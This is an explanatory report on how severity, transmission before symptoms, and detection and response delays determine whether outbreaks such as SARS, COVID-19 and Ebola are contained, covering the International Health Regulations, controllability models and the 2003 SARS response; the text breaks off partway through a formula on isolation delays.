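# How perceived severity and speed of onset shape whether dangerous incidents get contained: SARS, MERS, Ebola, H5N1, COVID-19 and AI incidents

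## What severity, speed and delay mean in an outbreak

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a viral pneumonia that emerged in southern China in late 2002, killed about 800 people before health authorities contained it. COVID-19, which is caused by a related virus, has killed millions since the end of 2019 and still circulates. Among other dangerous outbreaks, too, some stop within months and others grow until nobody can stop them. People who write rules for accidents with artificial intelligence face a similar problem, because the harm there may also come long after the event that caused it.

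A popular explanation for why some outbreaks are contained and others are not is that fear drives the response. On this view, a disease that kills visibly and soon after infection prompts decisive action, while mild early illness and a long delay before the deaths let governments put off acting until it is too late. The argument depends on perceived severity, meaning how dangerous the public and decision-makers believe an incident to be at the time, regardless of how dangerous it later proves to be. It is plausible but hard to test, because frightening diseases tend to differ from mild ones in other ways that could produce the same outcomes.

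The biology of transmission is the most serious rival explanation for why some outbreaks are contained and others are not. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues write in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (2026) that a key reason SARS ended and COVID-19 did not is that a substantial share of COVID-19 infections come from people who have no symptoms when they pass the virus on. Isolating people who are sick does little to prevent these infections. If this fully explains the difference, a more frightened public would have slowed the pandemic but perhaps not stopped it.

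State capacity could matter as much. Whether a country can control an outbreak may depend on its having isolation rooms, laboratories and people to trace contacts. Earlier experience might help too, since a health service that has fought one dangerous virus may keep the plans and habits for the next. Thompson and colleagues note that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people in South Korea accepted mass testing and contact tracing, which held transmission down, whereas Italy and the UK needed stricter measures. All three countries faced the same virus, so the virus alone cannot explain that difference, though people's perception of it might. Closing every school and workplace also disrupts life far more than isolating two hundred patients, and a government may hold back from closures for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous it considers the disease.

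Containment means ending all chains of transmission or confining them to a known group. Officials usually try to eliminate Ebola from a territory, but in other outbreaks they often aim for less. In 2022 and 2023, the British government aimed only to keep the average mpox case from causing more than one new case. Many COVID-19 lockdowns had the still narrower aim of protecting hospitals, which a lockdown can achieve without containing the virus.

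### How deadly a disease is and how deadly it looks

The case fatality ratio (CFR) is the number of deaths divided by the number of identified cases. The infection fatality ratio (IFR) is the number of deaths divided by all infections, identified or not. Suppose a virus infects 1,000 people in a town and ten of them die. Most of the others have a cough and stay at home, and doctors identify only the 100 who reach hospital, including the ten who die. Because doctors missed 900 infections, the CFR is 10 per cent, ten times the IFR of 1 per cent, and the virus looks deadlier than it is.

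The 900 missed cases raise the CFR, which may alarm officials into acting, but no contact tracer is looking for those people, some of whom are infectious. So an outbreak can have a high early CFR when it is already spreading undetected.

The delay between diagnosis and death has the opposite effect, making the CFR too low. Patients take days or weeks to die, and in a growing outbreak many of the known cases are too recent to have had an outcome. If case numbers double every week, and patients who die do so two weeks after diagnosis, today's deaths come from a case count a quarter the size of today's. A disease that will eventually kill 10 per cent of its identified patients would then show a CFR of 2.5 per cent. In the first weeks officials seldom know which error is larger, so their perception of severity rests partly on a number that could be too high or too low.

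The current epidemic of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is caused by Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the virus behind most Ebola outbreaks. The World Health Organization's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases by 17 November, 5,678 of them fatal, for a crude case fatality ratio (CFR) of 48.9 per cent. A crude ratio does not correct for patients who are still ill or for infections that no laboratory confirmed.

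### Speed, and the cost of finding out late

The incubation period is the time from infection to symptoms, and the latent period is the time from infection to becoming infectious. Someone who catches a virus on Monday, becomes infectious on Thursday and falls ill on Saturday has a latent period of three days and an incubation period of five, and can infect others for two days while feeling well. If symptoms instead came on Thursday and infectiousness on Saturday, doctors would have two days to isolate the patient before anyone else was at risk. Epidemiologists use the Greek letter theta for the share of transmission that happens before symptoms or without them.

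Latency is the time between the start of a harmful process and the first harm anyone can see. It describes the whole event, unlike the latent period, which applies to a single infected person. If a virus causes what looks like a cold in its first forty patients and kills the forty-first, the outbreak's latency may be weeks even though each patient's incubation period was a few days.

The basic reproduction number (R0) is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes any measures. With an R0 of 3, one case leads to three, then nine, then 27. When some people are immune or take precautions, modellers use the effective reproduction number, R, and an outbreak shrinks while R stays below one. Neither number includes time, so an outbreak's speed also depends on the generation time, the interval between one person's infection and the infections that person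 causes. At an R0 of 2 and a generation time of five days, new infections double about every five days (the doubling time). HIV has a much longer generation time than influenza, so at the same R0 it would take far longer to grow by the same amount.

The size of an outbreak when control measures take effect depends partly on two delays. Detection lag is the time from the first case to its correct identification by someone able to act. Response lag is the time from that identification until measures take effect. Suppose the first case occurs on 1 March, a laboratory identifies the virus on 5 April, and isolation and tracing begin to work on 12 April. The detection lag is five weeks and the response lag is one. If cases double weekly, the outbreak grows 32-fold by the time the virus is identified and 64-fold by the time the measures take effect. In general, the growth factor is 2^(L/T), where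 L is the sum of the two lags and T is the doubling time. If cases doubled every three weeks instead, the outbreak would grow only fourfold over the same six weeks.

Isolation and tracing may contain an outbreak while cases are few, but they stop being feasible once there are too many cases to test or trace. The remaining measures are mostly population-wide, such as limits on gatherings, which work at any outbreak size but place a much heavier burden on society. Delay is therefore partly responsible for the burden of acting, which is listed above as a rival explanation.

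Delayed harm also makes it harder to see whether control measures are working. Thompson and colleagues describe how, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, demand for hospital care kept rising after effective controls had begun, because patients reached hospital some time after infection. If that interval is ten days and infections have been doubling every five days, daily admissions will quadruple over the next ten days even if infections stop growing today. A government that waits until wards are crowded before it acts will therefore face much worse crowding.

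### From the first case to containment

To contain an outbreak after the first case, people have to notice that something is wrong, identify what it is, decide what to do, and then carry out the measures and wait for them to take effect. The time taken by the first two steps is the detection lag, and the time taken by the rest is the response lag.

Severe or distinctive symptoms bring patients to doctors and make the public more alert, which makes cases easier to find. Mild or unspecific symptoms do the reverse, especially in a season when other infections look similar. Most of this effect comes from severity itself and doesn't depend on anyone fearing the disease, since a dying patient will usually reach a hospital anyway. Perception matters when a clinician must judge whether a pneumonia is unusual enough to report and which test to order. Mass testing can find people without symptoms,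 as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic, but someone must first think the disease is serious enough to justify the expense.

Perception has the most room to influence the decision about how strongly to respond. Thompson and colleagues observe that a large response is harder to justify against a disease with milder outcomes, even when the disease is controllable in principle. Restraint is sometimes correct because the measures would do more damage than the illness, but it is a problem when the illness looks mild only because the people it will kill have not died yet.

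After the decision, the public has to cooperate. People who think Ebola would kill them have a strong reason to avoid infection, which can help containment. But fear can also do harm. Stigma hampered the response to mpox after 2022. When Ebola broke out in May 2026, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) advised other countries against closing borders, because closures are "usually implemented out of fear and have no basis in science". Closures also push travellers towards unmonitored crossings. High perceived severity may therefore prompt fast action that makes containment harder.

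The first days of that epidemic also show that severity can speed up some steps of a response much more than others. The Congolese health ministry declared an outbreak on 15 May, after laboratory tests had confirmed the virus in eight samples, and WHO's Director-General raised the formal international alarm within two days. By 16 May, however, the province of Ituri already had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Ebola's reputation as one of the world's most feared diseases could do little to speed up the response until somebody suspected that the virus was present. The alarm was not itself a control measure, and the epidemic continued to grow after it.

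### What states must report, and what WHO can declare

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding rules under which states report health events to WHO. From 1981 they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), so SARS fell outside them when it appeared. The 2005 revision extended them to any event that might become an international emergency.

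WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) lists four diseases that a state must always notify, even for a single case: smallpox, poliomyelitis, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. This requirement is a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that obliges someone to report, investigate or halt. It is close to a pre-harm trigger, which fires on a type of event without proof that anyone has been hurt, because a farm worker with a new influenza subtype counts even if the only symptom is a sore eye. Ebola kills a far larger share of its patients than most influenza does, but it is not on the list. It is in a second group, with cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and some others, for which the state must work through a set of questions before deciding whether to notify.

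The same questions apply to any other event of potential international concern. The 2024 amendments single out clusters of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause. The state asks:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

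Under the IHR, a state must report an event if the answer to at least two of the four questions is yes. High fatality and cases among health staff both count towards a serious impact, but an event does not have to be severe to qualify. A new virus that had so far caused nothing worse than a fever would still qualify if it was unusual and likely to cross borders. In practice, however, officials of the affected state judge each answer, and they know that a report may itself bring on the trade restrictions covered by the fourth question.

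Under the rules, national authorities must also be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, and they must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The notification deadline is in Article 6, which the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces in its amended form. Both periods begin only after someone has reported an event, so a virus that nobody has noticed can spread for months without any state missing a deadline.

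Once WHO knows of an event, its Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The event must be extraordinary, put other states at risk through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. No minimum number of cases or deaths is required. The Director-General consults the affected state and normally hears from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. In May 2026, the Director-General declared a PHEIC for Ebola before the committee had met, for the first time in WHO's history, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat*. States are not legally bound to follow the recommendations that come after a PHEIC is declared.

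The 2024 amendments added a higher level, the pandemic emergency, which is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions. The disease must have spread widely to and within several states, be exceeding what their health systems can handle, and be causing substantial social or economic disruption. A high risk of any of these also counts. The disease must also require rapid international action involving whole governments and societies. Lethality is not one of the conditions, so a lethal disease such as Ebola may not qualify. In May the Director-General found that the Ebola epidemic was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency, and reached the same conclusion in August after the *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), although the committee regarded the epidemic's rapid growth with grave concern. The Director-General kept the PHEIC in place on 18 November.

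The amended text has been in force in most countries since 19 September 2025. WHO's *International Health Regulations* lists 182 of 196 states parties as covered, but that count predates September 2026, when the amendments were due to take effect for a few more states on a slower timetable. Eleven governments rejected the amendments, including those of the United States, Canada, Germany and Brazil, though several did so only until their parliaments could approve them. Where a rejection still stands, the older text applies and the PHEIC remains the highest alarm.

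## When isolating the sick is enough to stop a disease

A new virus usually has no vaccine or effective drug, but health services can still isolate people who have symptoms and trace and quarantine their contacts. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) works out which diseases these two measures can stop. The answer depends on two properties of the disease, R0 and theta, and on how well people carry out the measures. The paper's equations do not include the share of patients who die.

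### The control condition

In the model, a person's infectiousness rises and falls over the days after infection. R0 is the sum of that infectiousness, and theta is the share of R0 passed on while the person has no symptoms.

Suppose that every patient enters perfect isolation as soon as symptoms begin. Isolation then prevents all the later infections and none of the earlier ones, so each case causes R0 × theta new cases instead of R0. The outbreak shrinks if this product is below one, which gives the condition

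theta < 1/R0

At an R0 of 3, perfect isolation works as long as less than a third of transmission happens without symptoms. At an R0 of 10, the limit is a tenth.

Real isolation is imperfect, because some patients stay at home and others infect a nurse. Let ε (epsilon) be the fraction of transmission from people with symptoms that isolation prevents. Each case still causes R0 × theta infections without symptoms, plus R0 × (1 − theta) × (1 − ε) infections after symptoms begin. The sum is

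R = R0 × (1 − ε + ε × theta)

For R to fall below one, isolation must be at least this effective:

ε > (1 − 1/R0) / (1 − theta)

If theta is larger than 1/R0, the required effectiveness exceeds 100 per cent, so even perfect isolation of the sick cannot stop the disease.

A less contagious disease can therefore be harder to stop than a more contagious one. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) compares a disease with an R0 of 4 that spreads only after symptoms begin with one that has an R0 of 2 and spreads mostly before they begin. Stopping the first requires a 75 per cent cut in transmission, which sick people can achieve by staying at home. Stopping the second requires a cut of only 50 per cent, but unless a government can find infected people very quickly, it has to restrict people who feel well.

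Fraser and colleagues describe a best case, assuming that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, that the outbreak is still small, and that people are isolated as soon as they show symptoms.

### Which diseases meet the condition

Fraser and colleagues estimated R0 and theta for four infections from published studies.

| Disease | R0 | Theta | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 | below 11% | Effective isolation is enough |
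| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | Isolation with contact tracing is enough |
| Pandemic influenza | below 21 | 30–50% | Very hard to control, even with both |
| HIV | up to about 5 | above 80% | Both together would have done little early on |

The estimate of theta for SARS, only 11 per cent, is an upper limit. Patients fell ill about four days after infection on average, and their virus shedding peaked five to ten days after symptoms began. Fraser and colleagues assumed the earliest plausible peak, which made theta as large as the data allowed. They knew of no confirmed case of someone without symptoms passing the virus on.

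The smallpox estimate is more contentious. Day, Park and colleagues (2006), in *When Is Quarantine a Useful Control Strategy for Emerging Infectious Diseases?*, used textbook figures on incubation and infectious periods to put theta close to 100 per cent. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a symptom, since the fever comes before the rash. The lower estimate looks more plausible because it comes from a detailed analysis of a Nigerian outbreak and fits the figures in Klinkenberg, Fraser and Heesterbeek (2006), *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics*, which imply that patients become infectious only about half a day before they fall ill.

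*SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms* (Johansson, Quandelacy and colleagues, 2021) estimated a theta of 59 per cent for COVID-19. People who later fell ill accounted for 35 points of this, and people who never had symptoms for the other 24. The split depends on assumptions, such as that 30 per cent of infected people never have symptoms and are three quarters as infectious as the rest. When Johansson and colleagues varied these assumptions, theta stayed above 50 per cent in most combinations. The modelling studies in a later review, *Occurrence and transmission potential of asymptomatic and presymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections*, mostly attribute less than 15 per cent of transmission to people who never have symptoms and more than 40 per cent to people who have not yet developed them.

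Suppose two diseases both have an R0 of 3, but one has a theta of 11 per cent, the upper limit for SARS, and the other has a theta of 59 per cent, like COVID-19. Under perfect isolation, each case of the SARS-like disease causes 0.33 new cases and each case of the COVID-like disease causes 1.77. If isolation is 90 per cent effective, they cause 0.60 and 1.89. The SARS-like disease remains under control until effectiveness drops to about 75 per cent. At 50 per cent, each case causes 1.67 others, so the epidemic grows despite the low theta. The COVID-like disease grows in all these scenarios. Even with a theta of 40 per cent, it would grow under perfect isolation, since 3 × 0.4 is 1.2.

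### What contact tracing adds

Tracing and quarantining contacts can prevent infections that isolation misses, because it separates people from others before they have symptoms. In the simulations by Fraser and colleagues, tracing adds little when theta is low, because isolation alone is enough, and it fails when theta is very high. At intermediate values, it can cut transmission by up to a further factor of four, provided isolation is more than 90 per cent effective. Tracing depends on isolation because tracers start from patients whom doctors have already found.

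Day and colleagues calculated how many infections quarantine prevents when isolation alone would eventually end the outbreak. If each case causes 0.5 others under isolation, perfect quarantine prevents only one infection for every person infected at the start. If each case causes 0.9 others, perfect quarantine prevents nine. Mass quarantine is therefore useful mainly where isolation barely controls the outbreak. During the SARS outbreak, only a tiny percentage of quarantined people turned out to have the virus.

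Tracers must also be quick. Klinkenberg and colleagues considered diseases in which each case infects 1.5 others before doctors detect it. Tracing a third of the contacts is enough to stop such a disease if the tracers reach them before they become infectious. For smallpox, a third would still be enough with a delay of nine days at each step. For SARS, less than a third would be enough with a delay of nearly three days. For influenza, tracing barely works without a delay and fails with a delay of about half a day.

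### Why theta changes during an outbreak

Theta depends on how people behave as well as on the virus. Suppose a disease has an R0 of 3 and a theta of 10 per cent, so that each case infects 0.3 people before symptoms and 2.7 afterwards. If hospitals then admit patients in half the time, the 2.7 falls to 1.35 and the 0.3 stays the same. Each case now infects 1.65 people instead of 3, but theta has risen to 18 per cent. With perfect isolation, theta would be 100 per cent because all remaining infections would happen before symptoms, yet the outbreak would be dying out because each case would infect only 0.3 people.

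Thompson, Lovell-Read and Obolski (2020) derived this relationship in *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* and applied it to 212 early patients, most of them in China. The average time from first symptoms to hospital fell from about 6.5 days in early January 2020 to about two days by 22 January. Getting patients to hospital that much sooner could have stopped a virus with an R0 of 3 only if theta had started below 3 per cent.

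The condition theta < 1/R0 applies to theta at the start of an outbreak, before anyone reacts. A high value measured later may mean that isolation is working. The literature is confusing because Fraser and colleagues also use theta for the share of potential transmission that happens before a patient is isolated. Faster isolation lowers theta in this second sense.

### What a delay costs

A disease that meets the control condition may still escape containment if the health service starts late, because cases grow by a factor of 2^(L/T) over a lag L when the doubling time is T.

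Pellis and colleagues found that confirmed COVID-19 cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments imposed restrictions. They also found that a national measure took about nine days to visibly affect the case count, because newly infected people had to fall ill, reach a hospital and receive a test result. Nine days is three doublings, so cases grew eightfold during that delay. Most early studies had put the doubling time at five to seven days. A planner who believed it was six would have expected cases to grow less than threefold over the same nine days.

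Knowing R0 could not have corrected that mistake. Pellis and colleagues point out that an R0 of 2.2 is compatible with doubling times of both 7.4 and 3.5 days, depending on the assumed generation time.

Faster information may also allow lighter restrictions. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulates a government that adjusts its restrictions to the latest case counts. When the counts were two days old instead of fourteen, total cases were 80 per cent lower and the average level of restrictions was 6.7 per cent lower.

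### The first death as an alarm

A death is hard to overlook, but it comes late. Brännström, Sjödin and Rocklöv (2022), in *A Method for Estimating the Number of Infections*, give a simple formula for how late. If the IFR is 0.5 per cent, one death implies about 200 infections at the time when that patient caught the virus. Those infections have kept doubling during the D days the patient took to die. The number of people infected by the day of the first death is therefore roughly

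N = (1/IFR) × 2^(D/T)

With 21 days from infection to death, the formula gives these totals:

| Doubling time | IFR of 10% | IFR of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1,280 | 25,600 |
| 7 days | 80 | 1,600 |
| 21 days | 20 | 400 |

If a disease killed 10 per cent of those infected and cases doubled every week, a government that acted on the first death would face 80 infections, which contact tracers could probably handle. If the disease killed 0.5 per cent and cases doubled every three days, the government would face 25,600. The lower fatality rate accounts for a factor of 20 in this difference and the faster growth for a factor of 16. Waiting for ten deaths would make every number in the table ten times larger.

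The formula assumes steady exponential growth, a known IFR that also holds for the first people infected, and a doctor who recognises the cause of death. It also assumes that everyone who dies does so after exactly D days. Some patients die sooner, and in a fast-growing outbreak they account for a disproportionate share of the earliest deaths. Brännström and colleagues found that with a doubling time of four days and a realistic spread in the time to death, the simple formula gives about twice the true number. The error grows with the speed of the outbreak. With a doubling time of three days, the formula gives nearly three times the true number, so the 25,600 would fall to about 9,000.

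Chance also affects how far a disease has spread by the first death, since the first person to die may be the third person infected or the thousandth. *Inferring the number of COVID-19 cases from recently reported deaths* (Jombart, van Zandvoort and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations of 25,000 outbreaks for each combination of fatality and transmission. When each case infected two others, the median number of cases on the day of the first death was 519 at a CFR of 1 per cent and 46 at a CFR of 10 per cent. The results varied widely. At a CFR of 1 per cent, 95 per cent of the simulated outbreaks had between 9 and 8,325 cases. A single death is therefore poor evidence of an outbreak's exact size, although milder diseases still tend to have infected more people by the first death.

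The same reasoning applies to any alarm. *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) shows that the expected number of cases at detection is roughly the number of detected cases needed to raise the alarm, divided by the chance of detecting each case and multiplied by the growth during the delay. Suppose that 5 per cent of infected people need a hospital bed ten days after infection, and that cases double every three days. The first admission then comes after about 200 infections, three weeks earlier than the 25,600 infections given by the simple formula. But a single patient with pneumonia won't raise the alarm unless the hospital tests for unfamiliar viruses. Liu and colleagues estimate that even with such testing, Wuhan's hospitals would have found COVID-19 less than half a week sooner than they did.

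SARS gave an earlier warning than COVID-19 because recognisable illness came before patients were most infectious, and because a larger share of them became gravely ill. It did not kill faster. *A comparative epidemiologic analysis of SARS in Hong Kong, Beijing and Taiwan* (Lau, Hsiung and colleagues, 2010) reports that in Hong Kong symptoms began an average of 4.4 days after infection, and the median time from symptoms to death was 21 days. For COVID-19, Brännström and colleagues use a mean of 20.6 days from infection to death.

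Officials can also correct the CFR for deaths that have not happened yet. The method in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* gives a CFR for SARS of 18.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 10.5 to 28.1) when applied to the Hong Kong data available on 27 March 2003. The final figure was 17.2 per cent. The correction does not account for undiagnosed mild infections.

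### What the model leaves out

In their 2026 review of controllability, Thompson and colleagues call R0 and theta a useful rule of thumb that leaves out factors such as variation between people. With many pathogens, a small minority of infected people cause most new infections. Tracers can use this by working backwards from a patient to the source, which may lead them to a crowded event and to everyone else infected there. But it is hard to predict who will infect many others, because that depends on the place and the occasion as well as the person. An outbreak can also die out by chance without any measures, which Thompson and colleagues consider fundamentally different from control.

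Whether a disease can be controlled also depends on the available interventions. Isolation and tracing could hardly have stopped the HIV pandemic, but drugs that suppress the virus helped change its course. Mass testing is harder to plan when tests are scarce. In *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch*, Demers, Fagan and colleagues (2023) found that when a disease spreads more before symptoms, the best use of a limited supply of tests is sometimes to test fewer people without symptoms, even though those people are spreading it.

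People who lose wages in quarantine may not comply unless the government supports them. An outbreak that a rich country could control may spread unchecked in a poor one, and the disease can then return to the rich country. Viruses tend to spread faster in cities than in villages, but may be diagnosed sooner there. A virus can also become more transmissible, as COVID-19 did with the Alpha variant, which forced Britain to tighten its restrictions.

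In Fraser and colleagues' model, severity matters only because it makes cases easier to find and isolate, which raises ε. For example, they write that an office worker with influenza may stay at work until the end of the day, but that during a smallpox outbreak most people with the initial fever would plausibly isolate themselves immediately.

For the SARS-like disease above, this could decide the outcome, because the epidemic grows if isolation is 50 per cent effective and shrinks if it is 80 per cent effective. For the COVID-like disease, isolating people with symptoms is not enough, however careful they are. If isolation were 75 per cent effective, the whole population would also have to cut its infectious contacts by just over half to stop the epidemic, and most of those people would feel well.

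## SARS, 2003: severe, visible and stopped within months

The first known SARS patient fell ill on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, a city in Guangdong province, southern China. Over the next two months, similar pneumonia cases appeared in six other cities in the province. More than a third of the patients who fell ill before February slaughtered, sold or cooked animals for food. Researchers later found almost the same virus in civets at a wild-animal market, so the virus may have crossed from animals into people more than once. According to WHO's *Consensus document on the epidemiology of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003), the provincial health bureau learned of an outbreak on 2 January.

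WHO received its first official report on 11 February, when China disclosed 305 cases and five deaths in Guangdong, a fatality rate below 2 per cent. Six weeks later China raised its count up to the end of February to 792 cases and 31 deaths. WHO's investigators had to wait until 2 April for permission to visit the province. WHO wrote in *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003), published that May, that the failure to report early cases openly had made international spread "almost inevitable".

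### A hotel, a hospital and a global alert

On 21 February a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong was already ill when he checked into the Metropole Hotel in Hong Kong. He infected at least twelve other guests and visitors, who started outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore, Toronto and Hong Kong. Singapore told Hong Kong on 8 March that three of its pneumonia patients had stayed at the hotel, but there was too little evidence to blame the hotel. According to *The role of the hotel industry in the response to emerging epidemics*, the first patient in a large Hong Kong hospital outbreak mentioned visiting the hotel only on 19 March, after repeated questioning.

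The alarm came much sooner in Hanoi. A businessman infected in Hong Kong entered Hanoi's French Hospital on 26 February, and two days later Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in the city, reported a cluster of unusual pneumonia to WHO's regional office. (Urbani caught the disease and died on 29 March.) WHO was already watching for unusual respiratory illness because Hong Kong had just confirmed H5N1 bird flu in a family. By 10 March at least 22 of the hospital's staff were ill. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, two weeks after the businessman's admission but 116 days after the first case in Foshan. The disease was the same in both places, so its severity cannot explain why the world took so much longer to notice the outbreak in Foshan.

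On 15 March WHO followed the alert with an emergency travel advisory. It knew of just over 150 cases outside the Guangdong outbreak, and three days later its count still included only four deaths. WHO gave five reasons for the advisory:

- The cause of the disease was unknown.
- Health workers and patients' families were at great risk.
- Antibiotics and antiviral drugs did not seem to work.
- Many patients, including previously healthy people, soon needed intensive care.
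- The disease had apparently reached North America and Europe.

The fourth reason was the severity of the disease itself, judged mainly from cases among hospital staff. In Hanoi, 25 of 26 infected workers had deteriorated rapidly, as had 24 of 39 in Hong Kong, so WHO could see that the disease was dangerous before many people had died of it.

At the end of March WHO recommended screening passengers leaving affected areas. On 2 April it advised people to postpone non-essential travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and later extended this advice to other places, including Beijing, Toronto and Taipei. A network of laboratories identified the virus in mid-April. On 5 July WHO announced that the last known chain of transmission had ended.

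### A death rate that kept rising

WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015) gives the final count as 8,096 cases and 774 deaths, a case fatality ratio of 9.6 per cent. During the outbreak, dividing deaths by cases gave 1.9 per cent on 18 March, 3.6 per cent on 30 March and 7.2 per cent on 7 May. The figure rose because deaths were catching up with earlier cases, not because the disease was becoming deadlier.

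On 7 May WHO raised its own estimate of the death rate to between 14 and 15 per cent, as CIDRAP's *Estimates of SARS death rates revised upward* (2003) reported. Its statisticians had first counted only patients who had died or recovered, but this gives too high a figure during an outbreak because deaths happen sooner than recoveries. They then used survival analysis, which accounts for how long each patient has been ill, and got 14 per cent for Singapore and 15 per cent for Hong Kong. The risk of death was below 1 per cent for patients under 25 and more than 50 per cent for those aged 65 or over.

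The final CFR of 9.6 per cent is lower mainly because mainland China, with two thirds of all cases, reported a CFR of under 7 per cent, compared with 15.3 per cent everywhere else combined. Nobody has fully explained the gap. Case definitions also affect the CFR. Taiwan removed 135 people from its count because their laboratory information was inadequate, and 101 of them had died.

So governments made their first big decisions when the published death rate was about a quarter of the final rate outside mainland China. Seeing young doctors and nurses on ventilators frightened them despite the lower figure.

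### Sick patients, and the hospitals they infected

SARS patients were most infectious in the second week of illness, often as their condition worsened. In Singapore, patients isolated within five days of their first symptoms infected few others. Health services therefore had several days to find patients before they became most infectious. Some patients spread the virus earlier, including two in Europe who passed it on within the first week, one of them on the first or second day.

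Few people were infected without showing symptoms. Hong Kong's laboratories tested 450 blood donors during the epidemic and found no antibodies to the virus. Of 161 residents without symptoms on a badly hit housing estate, one tested positive. The case fatality rate in Hong Kong was therefore probably not far above the infection fatality rate, and a search for sick people covered nearly everyone who was infected.

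Those people were so ill that they went to hospital, which initially made the outbreak worse. Staff who did not know they were facing a new disease treated patients without protection, sometimes using procedures that sprayed droplets into the air. Health workers made up 21 per cent of cases worldwide and 57 per cent in Vietnam. Of the 62 people who caught SARS in Vietnam and recovered or died there, 54 were hospital workers, patients or visitors.

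Because SARS transmission was concentrated in hospitals, infection control in a few buildings could stop much of it once staff recognised the disease. Hanoi sent later patients to a different hospital with precautions in place, and none of the staff there caught SARS. Hospitals accounted for less of the transmission in the two largest outbreaks. In Hong Kong, a single event at the Amoy Gardens housing estate infected more than 300 people when contaminated droplets entered bathrooms through dried-out floor drains. In Guangdong, many community patients had no known contact with a case.

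SARS also went unrecognized when patients had other illnesses. *Superspreading SARS Events, Beijing, 2003* describes a woman who was in hospital with diabetes when she developed a fever in April. Doctors treated her for possible tuberculosis. Eight of her relatives fell ill on the day she died.

### Five places, one virus

Hong Kong, Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto are useful to compare because the same hotel guest started all four outbreaks within days. Wallinga and Teunis (2004), in *Different Epidemic Curves for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Reveal Similar Impacts*, estimated how many people each patient infected from the dates patients fell ill and the usual interval between one case and the next. The table combines their results with WHO's final counts.

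| Place | Cases | Deaths | R, onset before 12 March | R, onset after 12 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 63 | 5 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Singapore | 238 | 33 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Canada | 251 | 43 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Hong Kong | 1,755 | 299 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Mainland China | 5,327 | 349 | – | – |

Vietnam's government asked for WHO's help quickly and reported its cases openly. On 11 March the French Hospital stopped taking new patients, except its own staff, and discharged everyone who did not have SARS. Health workers then monitored each patient's close contacts for ten days. On 28 April Vietnam became the first country to contain its outbreak.

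Singapore's first patient spent six days on a general ward without precautions, before any global alert, and doctors traced more than 120 cases back to her. The government isolated patients, quarantined their contacts and brought in soldiers to help with tracing and enforcement. Lipsitch, Cohen and colleagues found in *Transmission Dynamics and Control of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (2003) that patients who fell ill in the outbreak's first week infected an average of seven others. The average dropped to 1.6 for the second week and stayed below one in most weeks after that.

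Toronto brought a first wave under control and then relaxed its precautions. In early April, a 96-year-old man with a broken pelvis had developed pneumonia and diarrhoea on an orthopaedic ward, and his doctors attributed his illness to common causes other than SARS. WHO lifted its travel advice for the city on 30 April. On 20 May a rehabilitation hospital reported five patients with fever, one of whom had come from the same orthopaedic ward. Investigators then found eight unrecognised SARS cases at the hospital where the man had been treated. Exposure there accounted for 67 of the 74 cases that Ontario's health service recorded between 15 April and 9 June. Canadian officials concluded that checking for fevers at every hospital after the first wave might have caught the new cases earlier. The second wave partly explains why Canada's R after the alert is so high.

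On 16 April, Beijing officially had 37 cases, but a WHO team that had just gained access to the city's military hospitals estimated that there might be 200. Four days later the authorities announced 339 previously undisclosed cases, and their policy then changed quickly. *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Epidemic in Asia* (Zhou and Yan, 2003) lists compulsory home quarantine for contacts, a two-week closure of schools and universities, limits on public gatherings and special hospitals for SARS patients among the city's measures. Builders put up one such hospital in eight days, and it opened on 1 May. The last known patient in mainland China fell ill on 3 June, about six weeks after the disclosure.

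Beijing's late recovery suggests that concealment made the epidemic larger but still possible to stop. If SARS had spread more before symptoms appeared, the same delay could have put it permanently beyond control.

### How much faster isolation helped

Researchers usually measure the delay to isolation as the time from first symptoms to hospital admission, though admitted patients are not always properly isolated. In Hong Kong the average was between three and five days, with the longer delays early in the epidemic. Over the whole epidemic, Lau and colleagues found an average delay of 3.6 days in Hong Kong, 2.7 in their Beijing sample and 2.8 in Taiwan, and the delay shortened over time in all three places.

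A reduction of a day or two looks small beside an illness that lasts for weeks. Lipsitch and colleagues offer a simple way to judge its effect:

R with controls = R × (1 − q) × (Dc / D)

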